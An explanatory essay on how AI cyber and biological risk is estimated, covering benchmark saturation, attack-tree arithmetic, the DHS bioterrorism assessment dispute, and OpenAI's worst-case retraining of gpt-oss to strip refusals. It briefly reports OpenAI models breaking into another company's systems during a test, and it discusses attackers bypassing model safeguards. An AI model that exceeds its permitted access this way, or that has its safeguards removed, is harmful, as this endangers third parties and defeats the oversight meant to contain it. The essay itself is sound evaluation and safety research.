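Google DeepMind's framework assesses how much cheaper AI makes an attack. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that expense has limited sophisticated attacks to a few well-funded groups, and that the main danger is that AI could make the hardest parts far cheaper. They picked seven typical kinds of attack based on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, then looked for the most expensive phases.

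Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated how many days of work and how much money it would take to repeat each phase of thirteen major attacks from 2010 onwards. They assumed a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. The researchers defined a bottleneck as any phase that takes at least 10% of the total. This definition is looser than the one in the engine example, because a phase can meet this threshold without being the one at which most attempts fail.

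Preparing the tools was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen cases, and researching the target in seven. On average, these phases took about 36% and 19% of the resources. As a rough ceiling, if AI did both phases without using any of the attacker's resources, an attack would take about 55% less, and an attacker could carry out slightly more than two attacks with the resources now needed for one. To eliminate most of the remaining 45%, AI would have to help with almost everything else as well.

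That calculation suits a professional team better than a beginner. A median Google expert can do every phase, given enough time. For someone who can't do a phase, its cost is effectively infinite, and help with that phase could make the attack possible. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because working out a cost requires an assessor to convert time, money and knowledge into a single unit. They regard the two approaches as complementary.

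The last stage of the framework tests a model on tasks that resemble the expensive phases and compares its speed and reliability with people's. Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges, whose answers it couldn't have seen in training. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. They judged that AI was at that point mainly helping attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. However, these results are mostly success rates, and someone still has to estimate how much money a 22% success rate would save an attacker.

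The exercise may have been most useful for exposing gaps in the tests. Most existing evaluations concentrated on exploiting software flaws, and the model did better in some phases that they had neglected. The researchers found this by laying out the whole attack and looking for phases without a test, which a list of scores would not have shown.

### What the scores leave out

The risk depends on people as well as models, and benchmarks don't measure how many criminals would like to attack a hospital, how easily they give up, or what they would do after a failure. SaferAI estimates these factors by judgement, sometimes from very indirect evidence. For instance, it had no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, so even its estimates for email fraud depend on how well models do at hacking tasks.

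Murray and colleagues also leave out any change in defences as AI improves, on the grounds that attackers probably adopt it sooner. That is plausible for the first few months after a model's release. Over a full year, though, companies losing money to attackers will spend more on security, and they can use the same models to find and fix their own flaws.

In biology, the largest omission from benchmarks is physical work. A written test can measure whether a model knows why an experiment failed, but only a laboratory trial can show whether a beginner could then fix it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, examined the biological risk evaluations of eight AI developers. Published benchmarks were the most common type, and all of them had saturated quickly, meaning that models had come close to full marks, even on benchmarks designed to capture practical laboratory skills. Epoch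 AI found it hard to tell what this implied about the danger, because the tests nearly always leave out many complications of real work.

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review of hundreds of papers, focuses on the same gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk. Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence. The review covers benchmarks, uplift trials, the screening of DNA orders and developers' safety policies. An estimate of biological risk needs all of these, since a test score doesn't show whether a DNA supplier would refuse an order. Researchers at GovAI have tried to close part of the gap by modelling how a hypothetical test result would change the chance of an epidemic.

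The scores still have some value. After OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that benchmarks and expert assessments had already pointed to such an ability. But the benchmarks could not have given the probability of the break-in or its cost.

### When models solve the benchmark

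SaferAI chose benchmarks on which models still had room to improve, but Cybench would no longer pass SaferAI's test for a suitable indicator. In the October 2025 simulations, the best available model solved 55% of Cybench. According to AI World, Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated and "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" in 2026, and its Claude Mythos Preview then scored 100% at the first attempt.

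BountyBench is harder to place because its best scores vary widely across its three kinds of task. SaferAI put the best score at 12.5%, but that is for the most difficult kind, finding a flaw that nobody has pointed out. *BountyBench* (2025) gives best scores of 67.5% for exploiting a flaw that the model already has a description of and 90% for repairing one. The results in a database kept by the Stanford AIMS Lab are a poor guide to how current models would score, because they come from models more than a year and a half old, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

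Saturation is a bigger problem for a risk model than for a ranking of AI models. SaferAI asked its experts to assume that an AI model would usually fail at anything harder than the hardest task it had solved. That is reasonable for a model that stops halfway up the list of tasks. But when a model has solved the hardest task on the list, the assumption treats that task as the limit of its ability, although the result shows only that it can do at least that much. Two models with perfect scores get the same risk estimate even if one is far stronger. According to AI World, Mythos Preview went on to find thousands of serious flaws in real software, an ability Cybench could not have measured. SaferAI's estimate for a solved benchmark makes no allowance for ability beyond the benchmark, so it is not a worst case, even if it looks like one.

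Full marks can also hide differences between models, or leave people arguing about whether there are any. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Equal scores may mean the two models are equally capable, or that the tests are too easy to separate them.

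Several groups are working on harder tests to address this. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders, which most tests lack. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes new benchmarks that resemble whole operations more than isolated puzzles. But harder tests may not stay difficult for long. Axios quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". Each replacement also requires new expert estimates, since the existing ones apply to particular tasks.

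Old benchmarks may still be somewhat useful if assessors look at individual tasks instead of the total. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied a statistical technique from educational testing that identifies which questions separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. Many biology tasks no longer separated stronger models from weaker ones, but a set of difficult tasks still did. Recent gains were concentrated in that set, which researchers think is relevant to real-world risk. An average over all the tasks would have hidden much of that progress.

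### SaferAI's replies

SaferAI concedes most of these points and has published a long list of its own. Some of its assumptions raise the estimates, such as the assumption that attackers can completely bypass an AI model's safeguards. Murray and colleagues defend this assumption by citing evidence that determined people still can, and say that the risk model could include a probability of gaining access if safeguards improve.

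Other assumptions push the estimates down. If poor elicitation makes a model's scores understate its ability, the estimates for every scenario that uses those scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if they modelled it explicitly. They also think the method probably underestimates risk where rare, enormous losses make up much of the total, because experts find such losses hard to judge by intuition. They recommend modelling these losses separately.

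Proponents defend the heavy use of expert opinion by arguing that the alternatives are worse or unavailable. An uplift trial would be more direct, but nobody can recruit a state's best spies for an experiment, and a trial can only measure a model that already exists. Experts can map scores to risk in advance, so a developer knows how much risk a given score would imply before any model reaches it. This is a real advantage over trials but a smaller one over ceilings, which also apply to models that don't exist yet. Benchmark saturation reduces the advantage further.

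Proponents' best argument is that explicit numbers can be shown to be wrong, and they make the same argument against vaguely worded thresholds. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays flat, its makers have to find the mistake. For example, one of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group of a certain skill level will carry out substantially more attacks, enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice.

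SaferAI has not yet validated its estimates against real-world outcomes. It hopes to register predictions before uplift trials begin and compare them with the results, which would test its estimated success rates. Its estimates of the number of attackers and the damage they do will be harder to check, because AI models keep improving and attackers keep changing their methods. Even a clear rise in ransomware would be difficult to trace to one level of AI ability.

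## Attack trees and the case for modelling the attacker's choices

An assessor has to list the steps of an attack before lowering a worst-case ceiling or building up a risk estimate. Security analysts have made such lists for decades, often as attack trees, and the arithmetic of a tree sets a firm limit on how much an attacker can gain from help with a single step. That limit holds only under certain conditions. The most troublesome is that the attacker's choices stay fixed, which terrorism researchers have debated at length because attackers tend to look at the defences before choosing what to do.

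### Opening a safe

In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) explained the method with the example of a thief who wants to open a safe. That goal goes at the top of the diagram, with four ways to reach it below: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Each of these is a smaller goal with its own branches. The thief could learn the combination by finding it written down, for example, or by getting it from the owner. The analyst keeps dividing until each step is simple enough to put a value on.

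Branches in an attack tree are joined by OR or AND. The four ways to open the safe are joined by OR, since any one of them is enough. The two conditions for overhearing the combination are joined by AND, because the thief has to be listening and the owner has to say it aloud.

Values at the bottom of the tree determine the values further up. If the values are costs, an AND node adds the costs below it and an OR node takes the lowest. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack on a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the safe's owner paid that person more, a bribe might cost $80,000. The thief would then turn to threats, which cost $60,000, so the cheapest attack would cost only $40,000 more than before, even though the bribe would cost $60,000 more.

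Schneier mentions probability as another possible value but gives no rule for calculating it. For an AND, the analyst multiplies the chances of the steps, provided they are independent (success at one doesn't change the odds at another). For an OR, the chance of success depends on how many attempts the thief gets. If one method works 30% of the time and another 20%, a thief with a single attempt picks the better one and has a 30% chance. A thief who can try both has a 44% chance, since both fail 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8). The diagram looks the same in both cases, so the analyst has to decide which one applies before calculating.

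Engineers were using similar diagrams long before Schneier's article. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as a loss of cooling, and works back to the broken parts that could cause it. An event tree runs forwards from a first event through what might happen next, with a probability at each fork. Unlike a broken part, an attacker can respond to being watched. Schneier insisted that an attack tree is useful only alongside knowledge of the attackers, because their money, skill and willingness to take risks determine which branches matter.

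### When two trees mean the same thing

Two analysts can draw very different trees for the same safe. In *Foundations of Attack Trees*, Mauw and Oostdijk define a tree as a set of complete attacks, each one a collection of bottom-level steps. For instance, someone might enter a building illegally by stealing the key, forcing the lock or picking it, and then opening the door. Any tree that produces these three attacks has the same meaning, however the analyst arranged the branches.

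A calculation is therefore sound only if it gives the same answer for every tree with the same meaning. Mauw and Oostdijk found that this works when the rules for AND and OR combine as multiplication and addition do, so that a(b + c) equals ab + ac. The cost of the cheapest attack meets this condition, because adding the cost of opening the door to the cost of the cheaper way past the lock gives the same total as pricing each complete break-in and taking the cheaper one.

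Adding up the cheapest defence against each attack can overstate the cost of defending against all of them. Suppose guarding the door costs $300, while protecting the key and strengthening the lock cost $500 each. On a tree where the door appears once, the cheapest full defence is to guard the door for $300. An analyst who lists the break-ins by stolen key and by forced lock separately, then adds up the cheapest defence against each, will get $600 because the same guard is counted twice.

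Probability can go wrong in the same way, though it is not among Mauw and Oostdijk's examples. Suppose the thief has a 50% chance of getting through the door and can try two ways past the lock, each with a 40% chance. At least one of them works 64% of the time, so the thief gets in 32% of the time. If the analyst instead treats the two break-ins as separate attacks with a 20% chance each, the answer is 36%, because this gives the thief two independent chances at one door. The error is small here, but large trees can have many shared steps.

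Mauw and Oostdijk deliberately left out the order of the steps and any causal link between them. Researchers have since added features to the diagrams. *Attack–Defense Trees*, by Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, lets analysts place defensive measures at any level of the tree, so one diagram can show both the attack and the response.

### The most that help with one step can do

The engine repair from earlier is a tree with a single AND. A perfect diagnosis raised the amateur's chance of success from 1% to 5%, and if the steps are independent, no adviser who helps only with diagnosis can raise it above 5%.

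The general rule is that help with one step can multiply the chance of success by at most one divided by that step's original chance:

| Step made certain | Chance before | Chance of a working engine | Largest possible uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the part | 50% | 2% | Twofold |
| Finding the fault | 20% | 5% | Fivefold |
| Fitting the part | 10% | 10% | Tenfold |

This bound is convenient because it requires only one figure, the baseline for the step that gets easier, but it can fail in several ways.

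Most obviously, the help may reach more than one step. An adviser who doubled the amateur's chance of success at each of the three steps would raise overall success from 1% to 8%, more than a perfect diagnosis would. So an adviser who is fairly useful at every step can be worth more than one who is brilliant at a single step, and an assessor who looks only for brilliance will miss the first kind.

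Success at one step may also be linked to success at another. Suppose twenty of a hundred amateurs working alone find the fault, and one of the twenty goes on to get and fit the part. A perfect diagnosis gives the other eighty a chance too. If they are as good as the first twenty at the remaining work, four of them will succeed, for a total of five. But people who can't diagnose an engine may also be unable to fit parts, in which case the diagnosis doesn't help them and the total stays at one. Or the eighty might include many skilled fitters who lacked only a diagnosis. If sixteen of them succeed, the total is seventeen, far above the supposed limit of five.

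Conditional probabilities, measured as before among people who have got past the earlier steps, capture dependence between events, as the National Academies' *Risk Analysis* (2024) explains. But they don't fully solve the problem for uplift, because the figures for unaided amateurs describe the twenty who found the fault themselves, and the adviser's effect depends on the eighty who didn't. An assessor needs evidence about people who would have failed without the adviser.

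A new route can also open up. Suppose amateurs could replace the whole engine, a job that none of them manages alone but 8% manage with an adviser. Their best chance rises from 1% to 8%, and fitting the part is no longer a bottleneck because the new route avoids it. A simple check, based on Mauw and Oostdijk's definition, is to list the complete attacks and see whether the supposed bottleneck is in every one. The check can fail if the list omits an attack. Schneier recommends passing a tree to other people and revising it over several months, but still warns that an analyst may have forgotten an attack.

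Finally, the bound applies to a single attempt. If good advice encourages 400 amateurs to try instead of 100, the number of repaired engines rises from one to twenty. A tree of the steps doesn't estimate how many people will try, which is also what SaferAI's experts disagreed about most.

### Homeland Security's assessment

The largest public argument about applying this arithmetic to attackers was about bioterrorism. In 2004 the White House ordered regular assessments of biological threats, and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. It grouped 28 biological agents by risk so that officials could decide where to spend money on defence.

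The core of the assessment was an event tree. It began with how often a terrorist group would start an attack and ended, at stage 16, with the possibility of further attacks. Experts supplied the probabilities at the forks. Some forks represented chance events and others represented terrorists' decisions, but DHS treated both as random events with fixed odds.

A committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the assessment and in 2008 called this a fundamental problem. Storms can reasonably be represented as random events, but terrorists watch what the defender does and choose accordingly. The committee therefore wanted the probability of each choice to be "an output of analysis, not an input".

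Many of the committee's other complaints were about needless complexity. DHS had asked experts for a distribution of possible probabilities for an outcome instead of a single probability, although using only the averages would have given the same results. The model of how disease spreads needed data that didn't exist. DHS also reported only relative risks, without the figure needed to convert them to absolute risks, so a reader couldn't tell whether the highest-ranked threat was fairly likely or extremely remote. The committee unanimously advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected the faults.

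The committee set out its alternatives in the National Academies' report *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*. The simplest was to keep the tree, including the probabilities of chance events, but change the forks where terrorists make a decision. At each one, the analyst calculates the expected damage from every option and assumes that the terrorists choose the one with the highest. The committee also suggested that Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which uncertain factors affect which others, could make such a model more transparent.

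A more ambitious alternative has three stages. The defender spends a limited budget on defences that the attacker can see. The attacker then picks the attack that would do the most damage, and the defender limits the damage with whatever is already in place. A computer searches for the spending plan that minimises the damage from the attacker's best option. The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the part of the terrorists. It is a fairly cheap way to discover what the planners have overlooked, though it can't show how to divide a budget.

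DHS (2008) had already responded to a draft. It said that the committee had misunderstood the assessment, and that only one of the alleged mathematical errors was real, with no effect on the results. It argued that the probabilities already accounted for an intelligent adversary, because the intelligence analysts who supplied them had considered the terrorists' aims. DHS also said that a simpler decision analysis, run alongside the event tree, had confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings. This agreement offers some reassurance about the complicated mathematics but less about how the terrorists were modelled, since two methods can agree because they share a mistaken view of what an attacker wants.

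### Attackers who do their own research

The committee's criticism was part of a wider dispute over a formula that DHS used to set priorities: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. Murray and colleagues use a similar equation for AI risk, but with the number of attempts in place of the probability of an attack.

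Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the three factors are often correlated, that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous, and that multiplying them doesn't show where money would reduce risk the most. Using an average chance of success can also understate the risk, because an attacker can wait for a better opportunity. Suppose an attack would have a 10% chance of success on nine days out of ten and a 90% chance on the tenth. The average is 18%, but an attacker who waits for the tenth day has a 90% chance.

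In a later paper, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011), Cox and Gerald Brown, who had served on the committee, showed how an estimate can become wrong because the attacker learns of it. They imagine that experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker sees the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The attacker therefore chooses the third, and the attacks the experts thought most likely have no chance of happening. A different attacker might trust the experts and choose whichever attack they ranked highest, in which case a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

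Keeping the estimate secret doesn't remove the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded and there were no defences. The defender can cut the death toll of one plan to 100,000 or of both to 200,000. An attacker with only these figures would choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B.

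Now suppose the attacker can investigate B beforehand and learn for certain whether it would work. There is a 60% chance that the answer is yes. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which the defender has left unprotected. Defending B alone saves an expected 540,000 lives, while defending both saves 576,000. If the attacker can investigate both plans, and prefers A when both would work, the gap is much wider. Brown and Cox's figures imply these expected deaths:

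| | Attacker does no research | Attacker investigates B | Attacker investigates both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Defend both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The defender doesn't know which column applies, so Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst result across the columns is least bad, which here means defending both. This is a worst-case method in which the defender assumes the worst only about what the attacker knows, and takes the 30% and 60% from the evidence.

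The limit on help with one step also misses the benefit of learning which plan to choose. In the example, the attacker succeeds 60% of the time without research and 72% of the time after investigating B (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), although neither plan has become easier to carry out. Estimating each plan's success rate separately would therefore show no change.

Records of past attacks can mislead too. In Brown and Cox's invented data, some attackers are elite and others ordinary, but the defender sees only the totals:

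| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeeded more often with type B than with type A. The totals make type A look about four times as likely to succeed because elite attackers nearly always chose it. If the defender strengthens defences against type A and everyone switches to type B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

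### In defence of probabilities

Barry Ezell and colleagues, including the DHS manager of the 2006 assessment, defended probabilistic methods in 2010. Brown and Cox quote them as considering expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They also argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether the subject is a terrorist, a machine or the weather.

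Ezell later objected in a letter responding to Brown and Cox that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work on a realistic problem. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't allow for knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

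They are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the problem arises. In one case from their own figures, the ordinary method gives the right answer. If research can shift the attacker's estimates only slightly, say from 60% to either 40% or 80% for B and from 30% to either 25% or 35% for A, the attacker chooses B whatever the research finds, and the defender should concentrate on B. The formula misleads the defender most when the attacker's options are close together or the attacker can easily learn a lot about them.

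The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), written by a different committee, still accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a suitable way in principle to break risk into parts. That seems fair, since an analyst has to consider all three. Problems arise when someone assigns each one a fixed value separately, multiplies them and moves the guards to wherever the product is largest.

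### The worst attacker and the likely failure

DHS's stronger objection to the committee's alternatives was that if the model's terrorists always choose the most damaging option, the exercise turns into "worst-case based planning". Real terrorists, it argued, don't know which early decisions will lead to the most harm. Even the US government, after a decade of building models of the consequences, couldn't always predict them. DHS thought a realistic model would need the consequences that terrorists *expect*, but acknowledged that data on those expectations didn't exist.

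The committee more or less agreed with the description. It called its three-stage model "very conservative" for the defender and said "that is what good management does". No attacker can do more expected damage than one who always picks the most damaging option, so the model gives a ceiling, provided the analysts have listed all the options and have the right odds for the chance events. DHS's objection doesn't weaken that ceiling, but it does matter when officials use the result to rank threats, because the option that would do the most damage if carried out perfectly may be one that real groups would bungle.

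Michael Levi's book *On Nuclear Terrorism* instead examines how plots fail. This is useful because several weak barriers can together stop most plots. If a plot has to get past five independent barriers and each stops only 30% of attempts, about 17% get through. A planner who tested each barrier against the best imaginable attacker might dismiss them all. The calculation assumes that a plot ends when it fails at one barrier. A group that can wait, recruit someone better and try again will have a much better chance than 17%.

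Counting the ways an attack can fail doesn't establish how likely it is to succeed, either. Matthew Bunn in 2006 and John Mueller in 2009 built similar numerical models of the risk of nuclear terrorism but reached very different answers. This can easily happen when an attack has many steps, because differences in the estimate for each step multiply. If an attack has ten independent steps and an analyst gives each a 90% chance of success, the whole attack has about a 35% chance. If another analyst gives each step 50%, the whole attack has about a 0.1% chance. Neither estimate would look absurd for a single step, and past cases may not show which is closer. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) identifies the lack of direct evidence as one of the main sources of uncertainty in this field.

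The number of steps affects the estimate as much as the odds given to each step. An analyst who splits an obstacle with a 50% chance of success into two, and gives each part a 50% chance, halves the final probability without learning anything new. The 2008 committee advised DHS to merge stages wherever it could, mainly to reduce the data required, but merging also leaves less room for this mistake. A short chain is safer for a ceiling because a doubtful extra step can push the estimate below the true figure.

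### Rough bands for AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) apply these methods to AI and want to keep the probabilities. They propose that assessors trace the paths from an AI system's abilities to harm in society, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

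Wisakanto and colleagues also explain why the engineering version is inadequate. Analysts can break a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, then combine the failure rates of the parts. A modern AI model doesn't divide up that way, and it can adapt and fail in ways that nobody put in the diagram. This resembles the complaint about terrorists, except that the adapting agent here is the AI system itself. A person who uses AI to plan an attack also adapts, and changing how analysts model the AI won't by itself capture that person's choices.

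They deal with the shortage of data by estimating in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of giving exact probabilities. That is more honest than reporting 3% when the evidence is too weak to distinguish it from 6%. But it limits what an assessor can say about uplift, because a band from 1% to 10% would contain the amateur's chance of repairing the engine both with and without the adviser.

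## Whether a ceiling on AI help can be measured

An assessor can set a ceiling by assuming perfect help, such as an adviser who always finds the fault. A developer about to release a model usually wants a lower ceiling, and can try to get one by pushing the model as hard as possible in tests and treating the best result as the maximum. That result is a ceiling only if the testers got at least as much help from the model as an attacker could. It can also become too low after testing ends, as people find better ways to use the model.

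Suppose testers find that the adviser can diagnose 60 of 100 engine faults, and they report 3% as the amateur's best possible chance of a working engine. A few months later, amateurs learn to describe the engine's noises more precisely, and the same adviser diagnoses 80. That raises the chance to 4%, so 3% was never a ceiling. The 5% figure, which assumes the adviser diagnoses every fault, still holds.

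### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and alter it. The company can't withdraw such a model or add safeguards later. Developers had usually assessed open-weight models by counting how often they refuse dangerous requests, but that tests only the released version. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find the most help a determined attacker could get from gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity.

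The researchers assumed a technically skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but couldn't build a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained copies of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in each field.

Retraining made a large difference in biology. The released model scored zero on one set of long-form questions because it refused to answer them, so testing only that version would not have revealed its ability to answer them. The retrained version beat the human expert baseline on those questions, but it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

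The training barely improved the model's results on cybersecurity tests. The original model had never refused in those tests, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. None of the other methods the researchers tried raised the results by more than four percentage points. In simulated computer networks, every model they tested scored zero unless it was given hints.

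Wallace and colleagues then compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold. Gpt-oss scored lower overall on OpenAI's own tests, although it scored one point higher on one biology test. The two models scored about the same on external tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risks. Gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, but its lead was often small or nonexistent. The researchers concluded that releasing it might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

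The model comparisons are out of date because much stronger models have replaced all of those compared. Eleven months after every model had scored zero on the simulated networks, OpenAI reported that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test.

The method has held up better than the results, and it can err in either direction. OpenAI gave the extra training only to gpt-oss. The same training might well have raised the scores of the other open-weight models, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. The measured maximum may also be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more varied training data, better tools or more background knowledge might have drawn out more ability. They also warn that a series of open-weight releases, each barely better than the last, could eventually reach High or Critical.

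### What METR could check

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them. METR's table shows eight, perhaps because METR counts one of the nine as only partly addressed.

METR had marked six recommendations as highly urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five. In one of these, METR asked for further checks on the test of how well models find mistakes in laboratory procedures. The checks showed that an earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed the error and ran all the models again.

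The sixth urgent recommendation was to set out and justify clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI answered that the rating is a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't disclose the thresholds, how it had chosen them or how the preregistration worked.

This mattered because o3, the model gpt-oss was compared with, was close to the High threshold. It had already beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was using, and the error was in the fourth. A reader who knows that gpt-oss scored below o3, and that o3 was below High, still can't tell how far below High gpt-oss was.

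The review was also limited. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR's nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over the published text. METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions didn't change. OpenAI also didn't ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result. An attacker who downloaded that version would benefit from the start-up's spending, which the seven-figure budget doesn't include.

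### Inability arguments and their margins

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest kind for an AI model is that the model couldn't do the dangerous thing even if someone tried hard to make it. This is called an inability argument, and OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss is close to it.

Testing can't prove inability, because testers see only what they managed to draw out. The developer therefore needs a margin between the best result in testing and the level at which the model would become dangerous. The argument works if

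best tested score + largest plausible shortfall < dangerous score

The shortfall is what the testers missed plus what people will add later. Suppose a hypothetical model would be dangerous at 70 points and testers got it to score 50, leaving a margin of 20. If outsiders typically add 12 points a year by finding better ways to use a model, this one reaches 62 after one year and 74 after two. That margin is enough if the developer can restrict the model after a year, but people will still have copies of an open-weight model when the margin runs out. Forecasters have also mistimed advances in cyber ability, so an assumed rate such as 12 points a year needs a generous allowance for error.

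For gpt-oss, the inability argument was much stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. The model scored zero on the simulated networks, and several attempts to improve its performance gained almost nothing, which suggests that the tests missed little of its ability by the standards of the time. In biology, the gap between gpt-oss and o3 disappeared on the external tests, and some of the internal results had a statistical uncertainty of several points. Most of the safety margin must therefore have been the distance between o3 and the High threshold, which OpenAI did not publish.

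A margin also requires a test that the model fails. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but the tasks were too easy to provide one. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the trend from earlier models and on information from Anthropic. These were tests of software and research ability, and an attack would need other skills too, but a biology test that models can pass can't set an upper bound either. The problem seems to be growing. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder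 to measure.

Uplift trials fall short in a different way, because they measure what a model can do for the people who took part, some of whom will use it badly. In an essay for METR, a researcher who helped run a 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices notes that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although the models could have used pictures to help diagnose problems. It isn't clear how much this affected the results. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, so by the end the trial had tested models that were no longer the best available.

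The essay proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year and using quicker benchmarks for models released in between. If a trial shows more uplift than expected, the developer can tighten safeguards on models it still controls. The researcher accepts that this doesn't work for irreversible releases or for cases where a few months of extra risk would be intolerable.

Developers can also create a margin by acting before a model reaches the next threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a proposal from June 2026, would keep the existing thresholds for chemical and biological weapons as red lines and add warning levels between them. A model would trigger a warning by making a bottleneck easier to get past, even if nobody had shown that it could help with the whole attack. This suits the ceiling method, because a ceiling is reliable only if its list of remaining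 bottlenecks is accurate. Developers would still have to decide how much easier a bottleneck must become to trigger a warning.

### Anthropic's fivefold threshold

Anthropic published a threshold for one of its tests, a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. It set a fivefold uplift as the sign of significant additional risk. The group with only the internet scored 25%. Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, that five times 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible uplift is fourfold, and no model could reach the threshold.

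Ho and Berg said the threshold could make sense if scores can go above 100%, but Anthropic hadn't given the range of possible scores. The company also stated the threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Their best guess was that this meant the difference between the two groups' scores divided by the score of the group with AI. On that reading, it is the same as the fivefold threshold, because a group that scores five times as much as the control group has a raw uplift of (5 − 1)/5, or 0.8. If the control group scores 25%, even a perfect score of 100% gives a raw uplift of only 0.75, which is below the threshold.

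Even if scores have no upper limit, the uplift ratio depends heavily on whom Anthropic recruits for the control group and how well they search the internet. Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, which puts the group with AI at about 63%. If the control group had scored 10%, the same 63% would have been more than a sixfold uplift, and Opus 4 would have crossed the threshold without being any better. Reporting both scores alongside the ratio, as Anthropic's figures allow, at least lets readers see this dependence.

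A plan's score can also differ from its chance of working. Someone who gets nine steps out of ten right might score 90% and still fail every time because of the tenth. A count of critical errors is closer to what an assessor wants to know. According to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the document that describes a model's test results), people working with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in a virology trial, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. People did better with Opus 4.5 than with the newer Opus 4.6, so a difference of one failure may be mostly noise.

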